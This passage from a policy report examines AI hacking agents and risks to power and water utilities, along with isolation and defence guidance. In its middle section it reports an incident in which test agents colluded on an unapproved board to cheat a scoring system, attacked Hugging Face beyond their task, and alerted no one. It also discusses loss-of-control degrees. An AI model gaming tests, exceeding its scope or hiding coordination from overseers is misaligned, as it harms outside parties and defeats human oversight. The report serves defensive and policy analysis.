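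Agents could also accidentally stop fragile control equipment while only exploring a network. The true rate of such accidents is unknown, but if the chance were 1 in 1,000 per network per month, a state with footholds in 100 networks should expect about one accident a year, and a state with footholds in 1,000 networks about one a month. Most accidents would affect one utility for a few hours, but each would look like an attack to anyone who found the intruder.

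Several states may have access to the same utility's network, which adds to the risk of an unintended shutdown. Even close allies are reluctant to tell one another which networks they have entered. If two agents each changed a setting to hide from the utility's staff, the combined changes could stop a controller that neither agent had orders to interfere with.

### Losing control of an agent

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that published definitions differ widely, for example on whether people could ever regain control. They sort the cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, which gives three degrees:

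- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and stays below the economic damage that American agencies use to mark a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

By this measure, an agent that stopped a town's water plant for 90 minutes against its operator's wishes would be a deviation. A regional blackout during which agents kept interfering with the restart would be a bounded loss of control. No blackout on its own would plausibly reach the third degree.

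Stix and colleagues also distinguish misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what people intended, from malfunction. Even if a government solved misalignment, its agent could misread a device's address and stop the wrong pump. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task needs. That is hard to do for an agent sent to maintain footholds in a foreign power network, because the purpose of the operation is access to critical equipment.

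An off switch would help, but its designers would have to protect it from both the agent and the enemy. A utility's defenders or a third state might find the switch and use it, or exploit a similar weakness to take control of the agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one had told them to. OpenAI called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

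From 8 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, intending to keep them apart. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unapproved message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

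The cooperation began when agents got stuck on test puzzles that had no solution and looked for ways to cheat. One posted a request for help on a board that others could read, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. One agent became the main coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents that were nearly out of budget to join experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

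The agents apparently attacked to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. They had already obtained the answers by cheating, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the system to check how they got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents' reasoning also shows how instructions spread among them. Some noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. When one hesitated over this, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some declined to take part, but according to the Center for AI Safety, none of the 1,200 agents alerted a person.

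OpenAI took a long time to recognise that agents were coordinating. Agents first left messages for one another during training in May. By 4 July their activity had overloaded a shared internal service and caused an outage, the closest event in the case to an unintended shutdown. Staff treated the outage as a security problem, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. They discovered the coordination only after an alert on 19 July.

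OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out the two months before the attack and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. There were so many records that the team had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyze them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called its analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that the team could not rule out that the model had lied to them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives because they depend less on interpretation.

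The case is good evidence that agents with separate tasks can organise themselves, take on one another's goals and attack an outsider without their operator knowing. It is not an isolated case. Anthropic later found that its own agents had broken into companies from test environments it had believed secure.

The attack is weak evidence about power grids. The agents attacked ordinary computer systems and are not known to have touched control equipment. They were trying to get information, and stopping a service would not have helped. They ran on OpenAI's computers with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and a large share stopped on 12 July when their runs ended. Under Stix and colleagues' scheme, the attack was probably a deviation, since it did limited damage and people contained it within weeks.

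Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took a much more serious view, writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her personal judgement about AI in general, and she based it more on how fast the models are improving than on the damage done.

A state that used agents for pre-positioning would supply some of what was missing at OpenAI, including access to utilities and knowledge of their controllers. If the agents could message one another, a mistaken "GO" from one might reach all of them. This would matter more in a power grid than among separate companies, because the failures could combine into a cascade.

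### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American computer systems failed within about a week. Microsoft's services were down for hours, banks had problems, and an air traffic control failure stopped flights nationwide. The NSA's classified internal network also had intermittent outages. Officials discussed no failures in power or water systems.

On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told the House Homeland Security Committee that the recent outages were separate and caused by maintenance and technical changes. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* quotes him as saying, "They are not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack." The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said none of the outages showed signs of malicious activity. KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on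 cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* quotes the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as "98% confident" that no adversary was involved.

The known causes suggest accidents rather than an attack. The aviation authority traced the halt in flights to newly installed routers that had flooded its network, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Clayton linked the NSA's trouble to repairs of flaws in PHP, a language used by many websites. Two unnamed people said that most of the other outages seemed to come from efforts to fix flaws quickly with the help of AI. If so, AI contributed to the scare without an attack. Finding more flaws also leads to more emergency updates, and each update can cause a failure.

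Some members of Congress doubted the official explanation. Representative Dan Goldman repeatedly asked Clayton whether the NSA's failure had come from inside the agency, and accused him of avoiding the question. Clayton said only that nothing pointed to outside attackers. The Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, called the timing "too coincidental" and asked for a separate team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. Clayton had acknowledged the public's doubts, saying that the timing "can raise questions, and it should" (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages*).

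The request for a second review was reasonable even if the officials were right, because the first harmless explanation can be wrong. The managers of the second Polish heat plant, for example, blamed a contractor for what was really an attack. But a second review takes time. Schumer allowed about two weeks, while CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct the Polish intrusion.

### How such a week could go wrong

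Suppose several power cuts had also occurred that same week, during a standoff over Taiwan. Investigators would search the failed utilities for Chinese intruders and might well find one, because Volt Typhoon has been in many American utilities for years. The discovery would look like proof of an attack, but its value as evidence would depend on how many utilities have an intruder whether or not they are attacked.

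The table shows how much finding an intruder at a failed utility should raise the estimated chance of an attack. It assumes investigators always find the intruder when there is one. The first row starts from a 2 percent chance, as Mullin's 98 percent implies, and the second from 20 percent, which officials might assume in a crisis.

| Chance of an attack before the search | After, if 5 percent of utilities have an intruder anyway | If 20 percent do | If 80 percent do |
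|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 29 percent | 9 percent | About 2.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 56 percent | 24 percent |

In a crisis, the same discovery could mean that an attack is very likely or that it is still improbable. Officials would not know which was true, because no one knows how many utilities Volt Typhoon has entered. A government that underestimates this number will overestimate the chance that it is under attack. AI agents would make this mistake easier to make, because the number of footholds could grow faster than estimates of it.

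China could also misread the week's events. Emergency updates across the United States would close some of the routes Chinese hackers rely on. Beijing might conclude that the Americans were clearing out intruders before a war, and that it had to use its remaining access soon.

Advance authorisation would make both errors more dangerous. If either side had told its agents to respond to a blackout at home, a blackout caused by a bad update could trigger that response. In November officials had several days to establish that the air traffic failure came from new routers. An agent acting within minutes would only have data showing that many systems had failed at once.

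### Reasons to expect restraint

Fear of retaliation is one reason to doubt that agents will cause such a crisis. Governments rarely do all the damage they can. The NSA, for example, may well be able to seriously harm China's economy but has not tried. Fear of retaliation would not restrain a malfunctioning agent, but it can restrain the leaders who decide whether to deploy agents. The paper that proposed the term HACCA suggests that the United States and China might avoid fully autonomous agents if they found no reliable way to keep control of them. They might prefer narrower tools, such as a program that only maintains access. That would prevent some accidents, though a narrow tool inside a utility's control network could still stop a controller by mistake.

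Agents would also find it difficult to operate alone for long. A runaway agent would need computing power and money, and would have to hide from defenders and resist its own operator's attempts to shut it down. Its goals might also drift over time. The researchers expect early agents to fail to keep themselves running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to sustain themselves, because OpenAI was supplying the computers. Even a HACCA, which some forecasts put only a year or two away, might not be able to do so. A lasting population of rogue agents is therefore unlikely for now, but a single wrong command could still cause an unintended shutdown.

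The third reason is that rival states have hacked each other for decades, and this has rarely led to serious escalation. NotPetya cost billions of dollars, but no government treated it as a cause for war. In November 2026 American officials publicly ruled out an attack within days, although Clayton told the same hearing that threats from Iran had "dramatically increased".

Officials' behavior in the November case, when planes were grounded and banks had trouble, is reassuring. But they had working phones, several days to investigate and no confrontation with China that week.

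## Finding intruders, isolating control systems and restoring service

Officials could largely rule out an attack in November 2026 because they found other causes for the outages. Ruling out a hidden intruder is harder because a utility has to show that nobody is in its network. Governments have therefore begun advising utilities to prepare to keep running with an intruder still inside.

### Why intruders are hard to remove

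When an intruder uses a network's own tools, each action looks legitimate by itself. Staff can detect the intruder from a pattern of actions, such as an account logging in to machines it has never used before, but only if they have records of normal behaviour.

*Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), published by American and allied agencies, explains why even well-run organisations struggle to detect intruders who use a network's own legitimate tools. Many leave logging at its default settings. They rely on security software that nobody has adjusted to their network, and on lists of known traces, which attackers can easily avoid leaving by changing their methods. Their security staff often work apart from the IT staff, who would know whether a command was routine.

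Control networks keep even fewer records. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10 percent of these networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. If no sensor records a command as it crosses the network to a controller, investigators can't recover it later. In 30 percent of the 2025 cases the company reviewed, the investigation began because someone noticed the plant behaving oddly.

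Dragos also tests defences by imitating an intruder. Its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* reports that in 56 percent of those tests, defenders could not detect an intruder who used built-in administration tools. Dragos sells monitoring, so it benefits from reporting poor results. But organisations that pay for such a test probably care more about security than most, so the average utility could well do worse.

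A 2025 SANS Institute survey looks more encouraging. Organisations with industrial systems detected 49 percent of their incidents within 24 hours and contained 55 percent within 48 hours. However, they could report only the incidents they knew about, so the survey would miss an intruder who had spent five years unnoticed in a utility's network.

An intruder may have other footholds after a utility finds one. Volt Typhoon copied whole databases of passwords, so closing the account it was using leaves it hundreds of others to try. If an intruder has five footholds and a search has an 80 percent chance of finding each one, the search will find all five only 33 percent of the time. A second, equally good search would raise that to about 82 percent, but only if it used different methods, since the same method will probably miss the same footholds. A utility can avoid this uncertainty by rebuilding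 its network from scratch, as Littleton did, though rebuilding a control network may mean stopping the plant.

Robert Lee of Dragos expects new regulations over the next three to five years to help companies search for compromised sites, The Record reported. But Lee thinks some will never be found and that part of the infrastructure "will remain compromised at the current trajectory". Lee said it was perfectly possible to go and look, so the forecast is more about money and staff than technology.

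### What large utilities can do that small ones can't

The large electricity companies that Lee thinks can remove Volt Typhoon can afford sensors on their control networks and people to analyze the data. Many water utilities have neither. Chris Hughes, one of two water and wastewater operators in the town of Cavendish, Vermont, described being "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water.

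The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to OPB. WaterISAC, the group through which the sector shares warnings about attacks, has about 400 members, fewer than three for every 1,000 systems. Some members serve many people, so the group covers a larger share of the population than of systems. It is working with the National Rural Water Association to make membership cheaper for utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people.

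Volunteers fill some of the gap through Project Franklin, which is run with the hacking conference DEF CON and sends experts to rural water utilities. Its organisers are also starting a Water Watch Center, which will work through the companies that already manage security for small utilities. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official who helps lead both projects, says they will need federal money to reach the whole country. CISA has lost many of the regional staff who would advise utilities in person, although it has approval to hire 329 people for critical vacancies across the agency.

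A small utility may not be able to hire help after an attack either. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* summarises a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches in October 2026 than in October 2025 or in a typical month earlier in 2026, and some overwhelmed responders were turning victims away. Engineers who understand both networks and control equipment are even scarcer, and Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* notes that many are nearing retirement.

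One advantage of small plants is that people can often still run them by hand. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

### The CI Fortify guidance

CI Fortify is a joint effort by cyber agencies to prepare utilities to run without outside connections. Australia published the first advice in 2025, and CISA launched an American version on 5 May 2026. CISA asked operators to assume that, in a conflict, their telephone, internet and supplier connections would be unreliable and that intruders would already have some access to their control networks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It advised them to plan to run safely in isolation for weeks to months, even if the intruders had not been removed.

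On 28 July 2026, as Minnesota was disclosing the attacks on its water systems, the agencies published a detailed guide to isolating control systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, led the work.

An operator starts by working out the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver its service. It then identifies its most important customers, such as military bases and emergency services, and sets a target for how much power or water to supply them. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that a power company with reduced capacity can choose which customers to supply, but water systems aren't designed for that.

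Deciding which systems to isolate is difficult because control equipment often depends on office services, including the servers that check staff logins, keep clocks accurate and store backups. If an engineer disconnects the office network, staff may be unable to sign in to the control room. The operator has to give the control network its own copies of the services the plant needs and leave out the rest. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, Heidi Hutchison of the Australian agency said a company could do without its billing system for a week or two but would feel the loss over three months, the length of isolation Australia wants operators to prepare for.

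The operator then records every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' maintenance links, mobile networks and links to other utilities, and builds points where staff can physically cut these connections. Many utilities instead use software to divide one set of network equipment into separate zones. The agencies accept this only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who controls the equipment can remove the divisions.

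Staff should cut the connections in stages as the threat grows, following triggers that the operator has set in advance. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional electricity transmission company:

1. The company stops remote workers from reaching the control network.
2. It stops remote access from computers on its own premises.
3. It cuts all links between the control network and other networks.
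4. It cuts the less important links to other utilities' control networks.
5. It isolates the control network completely.

Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". The early stages cost little, so a company can carry them out in response to a vague warning and reverse them if nothing happens.

### Running by hand, and what isolation costs

The agencies warn operators that isolation will force them to do some tasks by hand for a long time, but give little advice on how. The method depends largely on the plant. Manual operation requires gauges that work without the network, valves and breakers that staff can reach, printed instructions and enough people. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, mentioned a second control system as an alternative to manual operation.

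Staffing could be the tightest limit. Keeping one person at one site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees. A utility with ten sites that need constant attention would need about 42 people, and a town with two operators could not cover a single site for three months. Many sites need only a visit every few hours, and the water stored in a tower gives staff time to drive between them. Staff have much less time to reach a substation when the grid is already unstable.

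An isolated control network also stops receiving security updates, and outside specialists can no longer monitor it. Staff have to carry files in on USB drives or other portable media, which may introduce malware. Suppliers can't diagnose faults remotely, and in a crisis every operator will compete for the same engineers, fuel and treatment chemicals.

Isolation also creates a problem for power companies because they exchange data with neighbouring utilities and grid operators. If many of them cut those links at once, automatic speed controls would still correct small changes in frequency, but operators would have to arrange reserves and reconnect lines by telephone, and the telephones might not work. Isolation could then make cascading failures more likely or slow a restart. The agencies advise operators to agree on a plan with their neighbours beforehand.

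The agencies can't compel anyone to take these steps. The Australian Signals Directorate is not a regulator. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would probably have to spend money to change their networks. POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* predicts a significant gap between the guidance and current practice at utilities that run their control software in the cloud or let suppliers manage their protective relays.

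Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, objected that isolation does not stop an intruder who is already inside. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that operators also need controls within their networks. His company sells such controls, but he is right about a program set to run on a certain date, which needs no connection. Isolation works better against a person typing commands from abroad, or an AI agent whose model runs on computers elsewhere.

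### The guidance set against Minnesota and Poland

A staged plan would have done little to prevent the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. Such a plan is triggered by a warning, and Braham's operators learned of the attack when the pump wasn't working. The attackers reached controllers directly over the internet, so the useful step was to find every outside connection and remove the unnecessary ones, which the guidance treats as routine preparation.

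The guidance better fits what happened afterwards. Plymouth's staff disconnected the affected equipment, ran their sites by hand and returned to normal within days. The state had detected the first breach on the Sunday. Its security chief, John Israel, said this early alert let officials warn other towns with similar weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. A town warned in time could have disconnected its controllers before anyone attacked them.

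The second Polish heat plant is a harder test of staged isolation, because the attacker came in over a grid operator's private mobile network. In the agencies' example, the first two stages stop staff from connecting remotely, and the third cuts links to networks outside the control systems. The private network might easily have counted as a trusted link to another utility's control systems, which the company would not cut until the fourth or fifth stage. CERT Polska recommends treating such a network as no safer than the internet unless the utility can check its security. The July guidance similarly tells operators to distrust any network that a telephone company provides.

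Staff at this plant began reloading the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., but the attacker remained active until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the controllers again. Cutting its outside links first would have removed that risk, but the managers thought a contractor had made a mistake, so they had no reason to isolate the plant.

Many organisations would have had the same trouble, since Dragos found that 82 percent lacked clear criteria for deciding when odd behaviour in a plant should start a cyber investigation. Without such criteria, an isolation plan may never be triggered. CERT Polska advises utilities to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Reporting them takes almost no effort, and this intrusion was discovered that way.

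The attack on the Polish wind and solar farms in effect isolated them by cutting their contact with the grid operators, but they kept generating. Losing remote control did no immediate harm there, although operators might have badly needed it if the grid had been short of power or had voltage problems.

### Rehearsing recovery

Ukrainian engineers improvised when they isolated substations by hand during the attacks of 2015 and 2016. American officials want utilities to practise isolating their systems before an attack. "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work," said Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at CISA, in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Rogers warned that small, separate tests can give false confidence, because a hidden dependency may appear only when the whole system is disconnected. But a full test on a working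 plant could interrupt service, so he suggested starting with simple tests, such as whether staff can reach one another when the telephones are down.

Industry also rehearses on a larger scale through GridEx, an exercise NERC has run every two years since 2011, in which utilities and government agencies respond to simulated attacks on the grid. Because the attacks are simulated, participants practise decisions and communication more than the physical work of restarting equipment. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested that physical work in 2018 on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, where engineers restarted a small isolated grid while another team attacked it. They had to treat their own screens and communications as suspect, which an ordinary restart drill does not require.

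In discussion exercises that Dragos examined, 94 percent of organisations struggled to contain an intrusion and 82 percent struggled to activate their response plans. These are organisational failures, and a utility can correct some of them at little cost by deciding in advance who may order a plant disconnected and whom to call.

Staff at the second Polish plant lost the controllers' logs by resetting the equipment. They were probably right to put heat first during a December cold spell, but a plant with a spare controller could install it and keep the original as evidence. Backups may also be unsafe, so the FBI and EPA advise utilities to check them for malicious changes before loading them. CISA adds that some software won't run until it has contacted a licensing server, which may be unreachable during an attack.

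CISA and its partners have been assessing how well operators can isolate and recover their systems, and in September 2026 they were preparing recovery guidance based on the results. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how many utilities could meet the goal of running in isolation for months.

### AI on the defenders' side

AI could help defenders find and repair flaws and spot intruders. Several programmes that began in the late summer and autumn of 2026 aim to lower the cost of security for utilities that can't afford it. Sabin lists efforts by the White House and leading AI companies, and a foundation set up by Dragos, the SANS Institute and the consulting company Accenture. The programmes were weeks old when Sabin described them in October, too new to have measured results.

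DARPA is funding a project involving Vanderbilt University and Braun's group to train AI agents that would defend water systems' control equipment in real time. Such an agent would have to be more careful than one in an office network, because its own scans could disable fragile equipment.

Finding flaws faster helps only if someone can fix them. Mike Searight, former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, explained that the manufacturer has to certify a fix and the plant may have to go offline to install it. TechRadar's *Critical US water systems are even less secure than we thought* describes a study by the security company Securin, which found that 42 percent of the flaws in American water equipment had no fix. Emergency updates can also cause outages, as some apparently did in November 2026.

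A supplier's number of known flaws is a poor guide to whether attackers will get into its equipment. Of the suppliers Securin examined, Advantech had the most critical flaws, but none was on the government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Unitronics had only two relevant government advisories, yet attackers took over at least 75 of its controllers between November 2023 and January 2024 through default or missing passwords. Using AI to search the controllers' code for flaws would not have prevented those attacks.

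AI-assisted repair is more promising for firewalls and office computers, which staff can update without stopping a pump. Intruders got into Littleton through one such firewall. Volt Typhoon has also used flaws that manufacturers didn't yet know about, which defenders' AI would have to find before attackers do.

AI may also help with detection, partly because hackers' agents are currently easy to notice. Ampyx Cyber cites a case that Google investigated, in which an agent tested 27 permissions in 23 seconds. In another, an agent retried a failed step until it had left 240 entries in the log. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects agents to become stealthier. For now, a simple program that looked for such rapid or repeated actions could catch them, but most control networks don't produce the logs it would need. Many utilities would therefore benefit more from sensors and logging than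 from a better AI model.

### Which measures stop which step

The table matches each measure to the step of an attack it interrupts. The last two columns are judgements based on the known cases.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | Known case where it would have helped, or did | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the public internet | Direct entry to the controller | American water systems, July 2026 | Less convenient remote access |
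| Replace default passwords and require a second login check | Entry, and movement towards the controls | Polish farms and second heat plant | A few hours per site, if someone knows the device exists |
| Update firewalls and office computers quickly | Entry | Littleton | Staff time and some interruptions |
| Monitor the control network | The hidden stay and the crossing to the controls | Littleton, where sensors helped trace the intruders | Sensors, and people to read them |
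| Bait files and security software on office computers | Disruption by a file-wiping program | Large Polish heat plant | Subscription and upkeep |
| Isolate the control network | The crossing, and commands sent from outside | Second Polish heat plant, if staff had suspected an attack | New equipment, staff and lost outside support |
| Manual operation and clean backups | Keeping service down | Ukraine in 2015, Braham, second Polish heat plant | Trained staff and regular practice |

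The cheapest measures that would have prevented known outages are taking controllers off the internet and replacing default passwords. The attack on the Polish farms allows something close to a controlled comparison for passwords. Some of the computers that displayed the state of the substations still used the password set at installation, and the attacker got into those and wiped them. Others had a different password, which the attacker tried and failed to break, and CERT Polska found those computers undamaged.

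Neither measure would stop Volt Typhoon, which enters through firewalls and uses real accounts. A second login check would make stolen passwords less useful, though attackers can bypass it through a flaw in the firewall. *Launched*, Dragos' announcement of its latest annual review, reports stolen logins for remote access in 73 percent of the incidents the company has investigated. The cheap measures would therefore mainly protect utilities against attackers like those of July 2026, while defence against patient states depends on monitoring, isolation and the ability to recover.

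Even the cheap measures have spread slowly. On 30 July 2026 CISA urged water utilities across the country to take exposed control equipment offline (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). On 17 November, 791 controllers of one of the models attacked in July were still reachable from the internet, though some may belong to factories or other owners whom the warning did not address. Censys, which scans the internet, has counted 134,000 exposed industrial systems in all.

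Many owners may not know that their equipment is exposed. Forescout found that seven in ten of the exposed controllers of that model were connected through mobile networks, often by a modem that a contractor had installed and sometimes failed to document. Disconnecting a modem takes minutes, but a town first has to learn that it exists. After the Polish attacks, American agencies advised operators to make their contractors and suppliers change default passwords, Manufacturing Business Technology reported. A contractor that set up the same equipment in 30 towns could use its customer list to correct the same mistake in all of them.
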